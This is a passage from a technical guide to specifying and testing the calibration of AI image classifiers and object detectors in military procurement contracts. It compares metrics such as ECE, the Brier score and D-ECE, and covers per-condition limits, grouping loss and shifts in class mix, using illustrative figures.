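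In practice, the measures may differ less than the example of A and B suggests. In the experiments in *Clustered Calibration* (2025), ECE and the Brier score ranked models almost identically, with a mean rank correlation of 0.94. ECE correlated only weakly with discrimination (−0.22, where −1 would be perfect agreement), while log loss correlated more strongly (−0.50). A buyer choosing between similar, competently trained models may therefore reach the same decision with ECE or the Brier score. But an acceptance test compares a product with a limit, and the buyer can't work out where to set that limit from the similarity of the rankings.

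### What the QinetiQ review means for a contract

Lane, who works at the British defense company QinetiQ, wrote the review of 82 metrics with some funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The review gives formulas, advantages and drawbacks but contains no new experiments. Lane concludes that no single metric is best, and that earlier comparisons each covered too few metrics to rank the whole set.

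The review is useful to contract writers partly because it exposes confusing names. Four common abbreviations each have two meanings:

- MCE can mean maximum calibration error or marginal classification error, a weighted form of class-wise error.
- ACE can mean adaptive calibration error, which uses equal-count bins, or average calibration error, a detector measure that gives every bin equal weight.
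- TCE can mean top-label classification error or test-based calibration error, which is the percentage of scores that a statistical test finds inconsistent with the outcomes.
- ICE can mean imbalanced calibration error or interval calibration error.

A specification that says "MCE shall not exceed 0.10" could lead to a dispute in which each side cites a different published definition of MCE. The contract should state the formula and name the software that computes it.

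The review also helps rule out metrics. Some rely on random sampling, so two runs on the same data can produce different values, which Lane considers undesirable for repeatable assurance. Others need the network's internal structure or the features it extracts from each image, which the government may not have if it bought only the score records. ECE with 15 equal-count bins is a defensible default for a general comparison of products. In one large experiment that Lane summarizes, it came close to the best results both at estimating the true error and at ranking recalibration methods.

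### Evidence that the measure should follow the use

Kirchenbauer, Oaks and Heim (2022) argue in *What Is Your Metric Telling You?* that the right measure depends on how people or software will use the scores. The Department of Defense paid for the study and funds the Software Engineering Institute, the research center where Oaks and Heim worked. The researchers tested three families of image classifier (ResNet, MobileNet and DenseNet) on six image collections, using six methods known to reduce the usual top-label ECE. Three methods change the training, and the other three, including temperature scaling, adjust the scores afterwards.

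One experiment tested calibration for users who look at a shortlist of likely classes. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the ResNet was right about 76 percent of the time. Five of the six methods reduced its top-label ECE, but almost none helped much when the researchers measured the probabilities of the five or more most likely classes together. Label smoothing, which trains the network on softened labels, made every measure worse except top-label error because it lowered the scores of the second to fifth most likely classes, which were already too low. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, all six methods improved the shortlists. Still, an analyst who receives five candidate vehicle types cannot rely on a top-label limit to make the other four probabilities meaningful.

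Another experiment covered users who need only a broad category. The researchers trained networks to identify species of butterflies and moths, then added up the species probabilities within each of six families. All the methods reduced the usual ECE, but some increased the error at the family level. A military equivalent would be an operator who must distinguish armored vehicles from civilian ones but does not need to know a vehicle's exact model. In that case, the contract should define the groups and limit the error of the summed probabilities.

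Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested displays that show a category such as "high" instead of a number. They counted an error only if the observed share of positive cases fell outside the category's range. On chest X-rays, an unmodified network had no errors, either for scores above 0.90 or for the lower range. All six calibration methods introduced errors, even though the unmodified network had the worse ECE. A contractor who recalibrated that network to meet an ECE limit would have added errors to the category display.

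The researchers sometimes selected images by their true class, for example only those showing one family of butterfly. This method is unsuitable for a calibration limit because even a perfectly calibrated classifier fails. If the classifier reports "tank, 0.70" for 100 images and 70 of them show tanks, its gap is zero. If the tester keeps only the 70 tanks, every label is right and the gap becomes −0.30. A contract should therefore require testers to select cases by the label and score the system reported, and to use recall to check how many of the real tanks it found.

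The experiments were also limited to whole-image classification, with no change in conditions between training and use. The results depended on bin size too. One classifier's full multiclass error was about 0.14, but it varied by 0.08 as the researchers changed the bin size. The three network families gave broadly similar results, so a program office can still rely on the main finding that an improvement on one measure may not carry over to another.

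### Measures for object detectors

Many military systems are detectors, which search a scene and draw any number of boxes, each with a label and a score. *Query2Uncertainty* uses detection ECE (D-ECE), which has the same formula as ECE except that it replaces accuracy with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object.

The contract first has to define a match. Testers usually divide the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two cover. They count a match if this ratio, called intersection over union, is at least 0.5. If the detector draws a box around a truck that is the right size but a fifth of its width too far to one side, the ratio is 0.67. That is a match at a threshold of 0.5 but a false alarm at 0.75, so changing the threshold can change the measured calibration even when the detector's scores stay the same.

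D-ECE treats a barely acceptable box and a perfect one alike. Localization-aware ECE (LaECE) compares the score with precision multiplied by the average overlap. Suppose a detector reports 0.90 for many trucks, every one is a real truck, and every box has the sideways shift just described. The detector is underconfident by 0.10 under D-ECE but overconfident by 0.23 under LaECE, so meeting the two criteria would require opposite corrections. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of person detection in infrared images, notes that confidence is entangled with box quality in this way but still uses ECE as its main test of calibration.

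LaECE makes sense if another device will point at the box. But a score that satisfies LaECE is not the probability that the label is right, and a fusion program that treats it as that probability will make errors. Using D-ECE for the score and setting a separate requirement for box accuracy is usually clearer.

Detectors also produce many boxes with scores near zero, and Lane explains that these can dominate the average. Testers often discard boxes below a cutoff, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 in Lane's examples. The government should set this cutoff according to what operators will see. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) found that choosing the cutoff with the lowest D-ECE leads to a cutoff close to 1.0, which discards almost every detection.

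D-ECE can also sort boxes by position and size as well as score. Lane reports that this has revealed worse calibration at the edges of images than in the middle, which matters for a camera that sweeps across terrain. Sorting by more properties also requires far more data. Five bins for each of the five properties (score, two coordinates, width and height) make 3,125 bins, and the inventors of the measure ignored any bin with fewer than eight boxes. Even if the boxes were evenly spread, a test would need 25,000 of them to put eight in every bin. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) used only score bins because its data set was too small for more.

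Finally, D-ECE leaves out missed objects because they have no score, so a detector that finds 900 of 1,000 trucks can have the same D-ECE as one that finds 300. Lane describes measures that include misses. One of them, the quadratic global calibration score, adds (1 − score)² for each correct box, score² for each false alarm and 1 for each missed object. Like the Brier score, it mixes calibration with performance, so a failing result could be due to either. A D-ECE limit with a minimum recall is easier to interpret.

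### Choosing a pair of measures

The same detector may need different measures for different missions. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak et al., 2022) describes a system that detects vehicles of military interest from overhead. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms do the most harm because they overwhelm a user who has little time. In long-term surveillance, missed vehicles are the greater concern.

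The program office should therefore limit the calibration gap among high scores for reconnaissance and among low scores for surveillance, where analysts will ignore low-scoring images. B's scores of 0.05 imply 25 tanks among 500 images, but there are 50. The gap is the same size as at 0.95, but an analyst who dismissed these images would miss twice as many tanks as the scores implied.

The table suggests a main measure and a second requirement for each of the common uses.

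| How the score is used | Main measure | Second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| An operator acts on labels above a set score | Calibration gap for that label and confidence band | Minimum accuracy in the band, and minimum recall |
| Software raises an alarm for one class | ECE of that class's own probability, with a bin edge at the alarm threshold | Maximum rates of misses and false alarms |
| A fusion program uses every class's probability | Class-wise error, reported for each class | Log loss |
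| An analyst sees a shortlist | Calibration error over the whole shortlist | Share of cases with the true class on the list |
| A display shows "high", "medium" or "low" | Observed accuracy within the range for each category | Minimum share of cases in the "high" category |
| A detector cues another sensor | D-ECE | Minimum recall and box accuracy |
| The government compares bids | Brier score on the same images | ECE |

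The second requirement is necessary because calibration and discrimination are separate properties, so limiting error in one does not limit it in the other. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend using ECE together with proper scoring rules for this reason. A single number that combines the two properties is a poor substitute. Lane describes one such score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and 1 − ECE, where higher is better. The near-certain version of B scores 0.90, while a perfectly calibrated classifier with 80 percent accuracy scores 0.89, so higher accuracy can offset badly misplaced confidence.

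With separate limits, a product has to meet both. The wording and numbers below are made up for illustration.

> On labeled images that the Contractor has not seen, half of which show tanks, the expected calibration error of the reported probability that an image shows a tank shall not exceed 0.03, computed over ten equal-width bins. The mean squared difference between that probability and the true outcome (1 for a tank, 0 otherwise) shall not exceed 0.10.

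Classifier A meets the ECE limit but fails the Brier limit, with a score of 0.25. Classifier B, with an ECE of 0.05, fails only the ECE limit, as does its near-certain version. Only the recalibrated version of B meets both limits. The contractor offering B can therefore pass by correcting the classifier's scores, while the contractor offering A has to build a better classifier.

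## Why a classifier can pass on average error and fail where it matters

ECE and class-wise error are averages over all the cases in a test. An average can be small while the scores that trigger an action are badly wrong, and a contract that limits only the average may then oblige the government to accept the product. The three examples below use made-up figures to show how this happens.

### Too few cases in the band that matters

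Suppose a detector produces 10,000 detections in an acceptance test, and operators act on any score of 0.90 or higher without a second look. Of these detections, 9,500 score below 0.90 and have a calibration gap of 0.01. The other 500 have a score of 0.95, but only 75 percent of their labels are right, so their gap is 0.20. The ECE is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0195, and the product passes a limit of 0.02. Operators would nevertheless act on 125 wrong labels, when the scores imply only 25.

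Each band of scores adds its calibration gap, multiplied by its share of the test detections, to the average error. If all other bands were perfectly calibrated, a limit of 0.02 on the average error would allow a gap of 0.40 in a band that holds 5 percent of the detections, and any gap at all in a band that holds 2 percent or less.

A low ECE limits only the average loss from relying on a classifier's scores. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) presents a theorem showing that when a decision's payoffs run from 0 to 1, a user who takes the scores at face value loses on average at most twice the ECE, compared with the best possible use of the same scores. Here that limit is 0.039 per detection. It applies to the average over all 10,000 detections, so the loss can fall entirely on the 500.

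Suppose a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, which makes 0.90 the right threshold for calibrated scores. The total penalty is 1,125 for acting on all 500 detections and 375 for ignoring them. On the theorem's scale, where a false alarm counts as 1, the extra penalty from acting averages only about 0.008 per detection over the whole test. The guarantee therefore holds even though operators make the wrong decision every time they act on one of these 500 detections.

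### Opposite errors that cancel out

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of day and night images, and a classifier reports 0.80 for all of them. Its labels are right 90 percent of the time by day and 70 percent at night. Overall accuracy is 0.80, which matches the reported score, so the ECE is 0. Using more bins would not reveal the difference between day and night, because every image has the same score.

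The result also depends on the mix of images. If 80 percent of them were taken at night, overall accuracy would be 0.74 and the ECE 0.06. A unit that operates only at night would see a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, even though the product had passed its test with no measured calibration error.

Ordinary recalibration cannot repair this fault. Temperature scaling and similar methods adjust scores without regard to when the image was taken, and at 0.80 there would be no error on average for them to correct. The contractor would have to adjust day and night scores separately, which requires the system to distinguish day images from night images.

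### A rare class among easy cases

Suppose a classifier gives 100 of 10,000 images a 0.90 probability of showing an ambulance, but 60 of them do. It gives the other 9,900 a probability of 0, and none of them shows an ambulance. For the first 100 images, the predicted probability is 0.30 higher than the actual frequency. The expected calibration error (ECE) for the ambulance class is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, because the other 9,900 images have no calibration error. If the contract limits the average ECE over 20 classes, the ambulance class adds only 0.00015 to that average.

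The scores imply that 10 of the 100 vehicles labeled as ambulances are something else, but 40 are. Operators who hold fire on these labels will also spare the 40 mislabeled vehicles, some of which may be hostile. If operators notice the errors and stop trusting the label, the 60 real ambulances lose the protection it gave them.

### A separate limit for each cell

The remedy is conditional calibration, which means checking the scores within stated groups of cases instead of over the whole test. The contract divides the detections into cells, each a combination of class, operating condition and confidence band, and sets a limit for each one. In symbols, perfect conditional calibration requires

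*P*(label is right, given score *s* and cell *g*) = *s* for every score and every cell

The test compares mean confidence with accuracy in each cell. The wording and limits below are made up for illustration.

> In each cell listed in the attached schedule, mean reported confidence minus observed accuracy shall lie between −0.05 and +0.05. The Government will calculate this difference from the detections in that cell alone. A result in one cell shall not offset a result in another.

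All three products fail. The first has a gap of +0.20 in its action band, the second has −0.10 by day and +0.10 at night, and the third has +0.30 among images it labels "ambulance".

In 2025 the Sensors Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory requested master's and doctoral research on this approach in a DAGSI topic, *Conditional Confidence Calibration*. The topic proposes calibrating a network's confidence for each predicted class, or for other known or inferred information such as the observation angle. The stated benefits are better support for fusion and possibly more robustness when field data differ from the calibration data. The stated drawback is that the developer could need more data to get reasonable calibration with low variance. Because the topic is a request for research, these are expectations and not results.

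The day and night example shows why the benefits are plausible. At night, a fusion program that uses the classifier's uncorrected score of 0.80 will favor it over a conflicting radar report with a calibrated score of 0.75. With separate calibration for night images, the classifier would report 0.70 and the program would favor the radar. The corrected scores would also remain calibrated if the share of night images changed, but not necessarily if night conditions changed, for example because of fog that was absent from the calibration data.

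For radar, it makes sense to group test results by observation angle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to recognize 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken from four depression angles, which measure how steeply the radar looks down. Each network had the same amount of training data. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but a network's mean confidence would have to fall by 31 percentage points between the 15-degree and 45-degree differences for it to stay calibrated. Testers can easily sort detections by angle because a radar's viewing geometry is normally known.

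### Calibration for each reported label

The simplest condition is the reported label. An operator always sees the confidence score with a label, such as "tank, 0.60", and needs to know how often that particular report is right. For this reason, Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that calibration should be checked for each predicted class, which they call top-label calibration. Many other papers, including Lane's review, use the same term for the pooled check that ignores which label the system reported, so a contract should spell out the condition.

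Gupta and Ramdas give a more extreme version of the earlier example in which tank and truck errors cancel out. Their classifier always reports 0.60 confidence, but it is right 20 percent of the time when it predicts one class and always right when it predicts the other. If it predicts each class equally often, the pooled ECE is 0, but the average of the errors calculated separately for each predicted class is 0.40.

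They found a milder version of this in a real network, a ResNet tested on CIFAR-10, which is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Among scores from 0.50 to 0.60, mean confidence was about 0.545 and accuracy was almost the same. Within that bin, however, the network was right about 20 percent of the time when it predicted one class and about 90 percent when it predicted another. The top bin, from 0.90 upward, held nearly 92 percent of the photographs. The gap between confidence and accuracy there was about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for one predicted class. Across four networks, the error by predicted class was often two to three times the pooled error.

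Temperature scaling made little difference to this error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error by predicted class ranged from 0.103 to 0.127 before scaling and from 0.103 to 0.121 after. Temperature scaling applies the same adjustment to every class, so it cannot raise the scores for one class and lower them for another.

Gupta and Ramdas also recalibrated each predicted class separately, and their results illustrate the need for more data that the Air Force topic mentions. With ten classes, the error fell from between 0.023 and 0.029 to between 0.018 and 0.021. With 100 classes, it rose to between 0.129 and 0.145. They had 5,000 photographs for recalibration, or about 50 per class on average, and suspect that some classes had too few. Their error estimate also put the separate method at a disadvantage. Still, a contractor who must meet a limit for every class will need recalibration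 data for every class, and the program office should expect to pay for it.

### Grouping loss

Checking each label separately would not catch the day and night fault if every image had the same label. The error that remains hidden is called grouping loss, and it arises when cases with the same score have different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.60. Sixty percent of the group have cancer, but it could be that everyone in one half has it and only 20 percent of the other half do.

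The Brier score can also be split in a way that shows this loss:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the reliability term from the earlier split. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. Irreducible loss is what would remain if every score equaled the true probability. In the day and night example, if all day images share one true probability and all night images share another, calibration loss is 0, grouping loss is 0.10² = 0.01 and irreducible loss is 0.15, for a Brier score of 0.16. A Brier limit would therefore respond only weakly to grouping loss, and the tester could not distinguish grouping loss from the difficulty of the images.

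Nobody knows the true probability for a single image, so grouping loss is hard to measure. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They sort cases into bins by score, then use a decision tree to split each bin into regions that differ in accuracy, using features the network extracts from the images. They choose the regions on one half of the data and measure accuracy on the other half, then correct for chance and for the width of the bins. The estimate misses differences within a region, so the true loss may be larger.

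They applied this method to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had a substantial loss on a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. One network, a ConvNeXt, appeared calibrated after recalibration but was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. Recalibration did not reduce the grouping loss. They also tested a language model and found no evidence of grouping loss on topics from its training, but did find it on new topics.

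These results suggest that pooled calibration is most misleading where conditions differ from those in training. A program office with a limited budget should therefore check calibration separately for unfamiliar terrain, weather and viewing angles first. The experiments did not include military sensors, and the loss of calibration varied between networks of similar accuracy, so buyers have to measure it for each product.

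Like some of the metrics in Lane's review, this estimate needs image features that the government may not have. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes using a more capable reference model in place of the unknown true probabilities, but the government would then need a better model than the one it is buying. Sorting detections by recorded facts such as time, range and angle is cruder, but it needs only the score log and the test records.

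### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a stronger requirement. The scores must be calibrated within every group in a specified collection, and the groups may overlap. According to Gopalan and Hu, the available data and computing power determine which groups to include.

Overlapping groups can reduce the number of checks. Six vehicle types, four range bands, three kinds of weather and two lighting conditions make 144 combinations, but only 15 groups if the tester checks each factor separately. However, checking factors separately can miss errors in particular combinations. Suppose truck labels are overconfident by 0.10 at night and underconfident by 0.10 by day, while tank labels show the opposite pattern. With equal numbers in all four combinations, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is zero for trucks, for tanks, by day and at night.

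In practice, some effects depend on a combination of factors. In another of Shaya's experiments, a few vehicle types had no training images from the test angle, and the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away. The network recognized these types 9 percent of the time when most other types had images from the test angle, and 22 percent of the time when no type did. In the first case, it assigned most of their images to types it had seen from that angle. The well-covered types would dominate a check of all vehicles at that angle, and a check of the poorly covered types at all angles could also hide the problem. Where the program office has reason to expect such a combination, it should make that combination a cell.

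Some measures of group error can still hide poor calibration in a small group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the standard theoretical measure weights each group's error by the group's share of all cases, so a small group can have a small error even when its scores are far off. The paper therefore also reports MaxECE, which is the highest ECE among the groups when each is calculated separately. In the day and night example, MaxECE is 0.10.

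Differences between groups can be large even when none of the errors cancel out. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports one classifier's calibration gap for groups of survey respondents defined by ethnicity and education. The classifier was overconfident in every group, but the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.116. With a limit of 0.05, it would pass for some groups and fail for others.

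Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, states that methods with statistical guarantees typically need at least tens of thousands of samples, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a minimum sample size that no learning method can avoid, even for some problems with fairly few groups. These figures are for building a calibrated classifier or for guarantees over many groups at once. Testing a few named cells is a smaller task, although each cell still needs its own sample.

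### Can any list of cells be long enough?

One objection is that any cell can be split again. Suppose the contractor corrects the night scores to 0.70 and the labels are right 70 percent of the time, so the night cell passes with a gap of zero. If the sensor is an infrared camera, the labels might still be right 85 percent of the time for vehicles with warm engines and 55 percent for vehicles with cold ones. The program office could add engine temperature to the list, and then find that accuracy for cold vehicles varies with the type of ground they stand on.

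The theory supports the objection. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that dividing the cases into regions splits grouping loss into a part that the regions reveal and a part that remains inside them. Better-chosen or more numerous regions reveal more of the loss, but the test cannot show that none is left. The dividing would end only at single images, for which calibration cannot be measured. *Clustered Calibration* makes a related point about multicalibration, that developers who choose the groups in advance may overlook others. The Department of Defense guidebook states a similar limit for testing as a whole, that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

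A contract needs to cover only the cells in which a wrong score would lead to a wrong decision. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea as decision calibration. The tester groups cases by the action their scores would trigger, then compares the average predicted probabilities in each group with how often each outcome actually occurred. If operators can engage, look again or ignore, there are three groups.

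Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on a network that assigns probabilities to seven skin conditions. A hospital would use these probabilities to decide whether to treat a patient, and could calculate the expected harm from its decisions. The actual harm was generally much greater than the calculated harm, but the two almost matched after the researchers recalibrated the network for decisions. They then generated 500 artificial sets of penalties, each with three possible actions. About five rounds of adjustment reduced both the average and the worst error in the expected penalty, and accuracy rose slightly. On ImageNet, the method still helped with 1,000 classes, but less.

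A contract can use a simpler test than the general theory requires. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with only two actions, but the difficulty comes from covering every possible decision rule. If the contract names the labels and thresholds that trigger each action, the tester only has to sort the detections by action and calculate the gap in each group. The contract should require this within-group gap because Zhao and colleagues' measure multiplies each error by the group's share of the cases, which would shrink the 0.20 gap in the first example to 0.01.

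Grouping by action alone would catch two of the three failures.

| Failure | Average error | Gap in the cell | Does a check by action find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cases in the action band | 0.0195 | +0.20 | Yes, because the band has its own action |
| Day and night errors cancel out | 0 | −0.10 by day, +0.10 at night | No, because the same score triggers the same action |
| Rare class among easy cases | 0.003 | +0.30 | Yes, if the label "ambulance" has its own action |

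Zhao and colleagues consider only decisions based on the scores alone, so their method does not catch the day and night failure. Operators also know whether it is dark. If they should act only when a label is at least 75 percent likely to be right, they should act on these labels by day, when 90 percent are right, but not at night, when 70 percent are. The program office should therefore group the labels by the action they would lead to, then divide each group by facts that operators or software will know at the time, or that could hold for an entire mission. Lighting, range and viewing angle usually qualify. A further division is worthwhile if users would act differently in the two parts, or if a unit might encounter only one of them.

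This rule gives a finite list, but it leaves several risks uncovered. One is a hidden group inside a cell. If nobody knows a vehicle's engine temperature in advance, warm and cold vehicles will share a cell. If an adversary then learns to keep engines cold, the accuracy of the night labels falls from 70 to 55 percent while the score stays at 0.70. The list also covers only the decisions the program office foresaw. If commanders later lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, operators will act on scores that no cell covered, and a new fusion program may use scores that nobody had acted on before. Finally, a passing cell guarantees nothing about a single detection. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee applies to the provider's average results and not to any individual patient, and the same limit applies to an individual vehicle.

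A search for unlisted groups can reduce the first of these risks. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* describes a test that checks all the subgroups in the audit data for miscalibration in a single pass, with fewer samples than multicalibration usually needs. It can find only groups that the data contain and describe, so it would miss cold engines if nobody had recorded engine temperature. It also works poorly as a pass or fail rule, because the contractor cannot know in advance which groups it will be judged on. The contract could instead require a report of the worst-calibrated groups that the search finds. If any of them affect a decision, the program office could add them to the schedule of cells for the next software version.

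## Stating the operating conditions and the test data

A limit for each cell works only if the government and the contractor sort the same detection into the same cell. The contract therefore has to define its operating conditions in terms a tester can measure. It also has to specify where the test images come from, because the same classifier can pass on one set and fail on another.

### From a mission description to a table

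Suppose a mission description reads: "A drone will watch roads for military trucks, by day and night, from 2 to 5 kilometers away." This leaves out fog, camouflage nets and the tractors that use the same roads. A contractor could meet the calibration limit on clear images of uncovered trucks and argue that nobody had asked for more.

To fill such gaps, the program office can review everything that changes the image. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, gives a useful starting list: the target's pose and moving parts, partial concealment, image noise, jamming, sensors with other frequency bands or resolutions, and target types that were not in the system's training data.

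Radar research also has a precedent for ranking conditions. MSTAR is a collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and researchers divide its tests into a standard operating condition and several extended ones. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes one such division, in which the standard condition uses training images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test images taken at 15 degrees. The extended conditions use test angles of up to 45 degrees, different versions of a vehicle, or added noise.

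A contract can do something similar with three columns. The entries below are made up for illustration.

| Factor | Required | Reported only | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and processing | Daylight and infrared cameras with image software 4.2 | The same cameras over a low-bandwidth link | Other cameras or software |
| Range | 2 to 5 km | 5 to 7 km | All other ranges |
| Viewing angle below horizontal | 15 to 45 degrees | 45 to 60 degrees | All other angles |
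| Weather and light | Clear day, clear night | Light rain, haze | Dense fog, blowing sand |
| Background | Farmland, desert | Edges of towns | Snow |
| Target variants | Trucks with and without a canvas cover | Trucks partly under nets | Burned-out trucks |
| Objects outside the known classes | Tractors, buses | Construction machinery | Boats, aircraft |

In a required condition, the limit on the calibration gap applies, and the government can reject a product that exceeds it. In a reported condition, the government measures the gap and reports it to commanders, but cannot reject the product because of it. In an excluded condition, the government does not run a test. The program office should classify a condition as required if operators will act on a score without checking it, and as excluded only if commanders are prepared to do without the score.

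The first row includes the software version because image processing can change what the classifier receives even if the camera stays the same. A new release that sharpens or compresses the video differently should trigger a new test.

Conditions that the contract excludes can still occur. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, deployed models are certain to encounter conditions that their training data did not represent. The contract should therefore state what the system must do in excluded conditions, such as withholding the score or marking it as unverified. Runtime assurance, a design described in the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, could help. A separate module checks whether an input lies outside the range of the training data and, if so, switches to a simpler,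 more dependable model. Testers then have to verify that the module detects excluded conditions such as fog.

### Which combinations count

The table lists factors one at a time, but every detection combines them. For example, a truck at 3 kilometers in light rain is at a required range but in reported-only weather. A simple rule is that a detection counts as required only if all its conditions are in the required column, and as excluded if any of them is in the excluded column. All other detections are reported only.

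The required column alone can produce 72 cells for each label and confidence band. The daylight camera works only by day and the infrared camera by day and night, which gives three pairings of camera and light. Each pairing is then divided by three range bands, two bands of viewing angle, two backgrounds and two truck variants. The program office could instead define cells by only camera, light and range, which leaves nine, and require equal numbers of images from each angle band, background and variant within every cell. The tester should still report the gap for each background and variant, since opposite errors can cancel out within a cell.

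Images should also cover each entire band. In conventional test designs, testers measure performance at a few points and assume that it changes smoothly between them. The guidebook warns that machine learning models do not always behave this way, so good calibration at 2 and 3 kilometers does not guarantee good calibration at 2.5.

Finally, the contract should name a source for each condition. Position records can supply the range, and a weather station can supply the visibility. Letting the system infer the weather from its own images is risky. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tried to estimate weather from camera images alone, and their estimators could not isolate fog. Recalibrating separately for fog would therefore require another source of information about when fog is present.

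### Why the class mix must be specified

The table also needs an entry for the share of each class among the objects the classifier will be used on, because a calibration limit has no fixed meaning without it.

Suppose a test contains 500 military trucks and 500 other objects, and the classifier labels 90 of the trucks and 10 of the others "military truck" with a score of 0.90. Ninety of these 100 labels are right, so the score is calibrated. Now suppose the same classifier is used on a road where only 5 percent of objects are military trucks, or 50 in every 1,000. If the objects of each class look the same as before, the classifier will give this label and score to 18 percent of the trucks, which is 9, and to 2 percent of the other 950 objects, which is 19. Only 9 of the 28 labels are right, or about 32 percent. The lower share of trucks alone has raised the calibration gap from zero to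 +0.58.

The same calculation works for any score and any mix if it uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

new odds that the label is right = old odds × (new odds of a target ÷ old odds of a target)

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9. Before scoring, the odds that an object is a target are 1 when half the objects are targets, and 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19 when 5 percent are. At 5 percent, the odds for an object scored 0.90 are therefore 9 × 1/19 = 0.47, and the probability that it is a target is 0.47 / 1.47 = 0.32.

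Even a modest change in the share of targets can use up most of a calibration tolerance. If scores are calibrated where 50 percent of objects are targets and the share falls to 40 percent, labels scored 0.90 are right about 86 percent of the time, an error of about 0.04 against a tolerance of 0.05. If the share rises, labels are right more often than their scores indicate. For example, labels scored 0.90 by a system calibrated where 5 percent of objects are targets are right more than 99 percent of the time where half are.

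Developers often train on balanced data because rare classes are hard to learn from a few examples. The guidebook describes an extreme result called "giraffing", in which a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes reports giraffes in pictures that contain none. A balanced training set has a milder effect, making the scores for rare classes too high, and a balanced test set would hide this.

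Because a fixed score cannot be calibrated for very different mixes, the program office can name one mix, based on patrol records or an intelligence estimate, and accept that the scores are calibrated only near that mix. Alternatively, it can require a setting where users enter the expected share of targets, so that the software can adjust each score with the formula above. The government would then test the system at two or more settings. The second option suits a system that will serve in several theaters, but it depends on a good estimate of the share of targets. If a user enters 20 percent when the true share is 5 percent, labels scored 0.90 are right about 65 percent of the time.

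The test mix must include objects outside the known classes. A classifier that has no class for tractors can only mislabel them or abstain. Suppose a classifier assigns 1,000 labels with a mean score of 0.95, and 950 are right, so the gap between mean score and accuracy is zero. If it also labels 50 tractors "military truck" with a score of 0.95, accuracy falls to 950 out of 1,050 and the gap becomes +0.045. The contract should state that such labels count as wrong, since a contractor might otherwise ask the tester to remove them as unfair.

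### What happens when the images change

The odds formula assumes that the objects of each class look the same in both places. Fog, a new sensor or an unfamiliar viewing angle breaks this assumption, and no simple formula predicts the effect on the scores.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, carried out the first large comparison. They trained networks on ordinary photographs, then tested them on copies with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five intensities each. Temperature scaling fitted on undamaged photographs gave good calibration on undamaged test photographs, but calibration error grew with the damage. On CIFAR-10, the median ECE over the damaged sets was 0.049, and a quarter of the sets had an ECE of 0.180 or more. Without temperature scaling, the median was 0.127. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of ten separately trained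 networks, helped most in the bad cases and lowered the 0.180 figure to 0.110.

The researchers also took networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on images that contained no digits. Most of the methods still produced labels with high confidence. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a classifier will report low confidence for objects outside its classes.

Artificial damage is convenient because the tester can set its intensity, but results on it do not always carry over to natural changes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers natural changes: new hospital scanners, different patient groups, different tissue-staining methods, and wildlife cameras in new places. The researchers trained 420 models for eight tasks and combined five training methods with ten recalibration methods.

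For single networks, the most effective step was to add a small number of unrelated images to the recalibration data. The researchers used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary recalibration images. This improved calibration under changed conditions on all eight tasks, and plain temperature scaling with the added images did at least as well as a method designed for such changes. But on five of the tasks, better calibration under changed conditions tended to come with worse calibration under familiar ones. For ensembles, adding the images often made calibration worse.

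If the contract limits the gap between confidence and accuracy only in haze, the contractor may lower the scores everywhere and make the classifier underconfident on clear days. The limit should therefore cover both overconfidence and underconfidence in every required condition. Bidders also need to see the condition table before they build the system, because the best recalibration depends on which conditions count.

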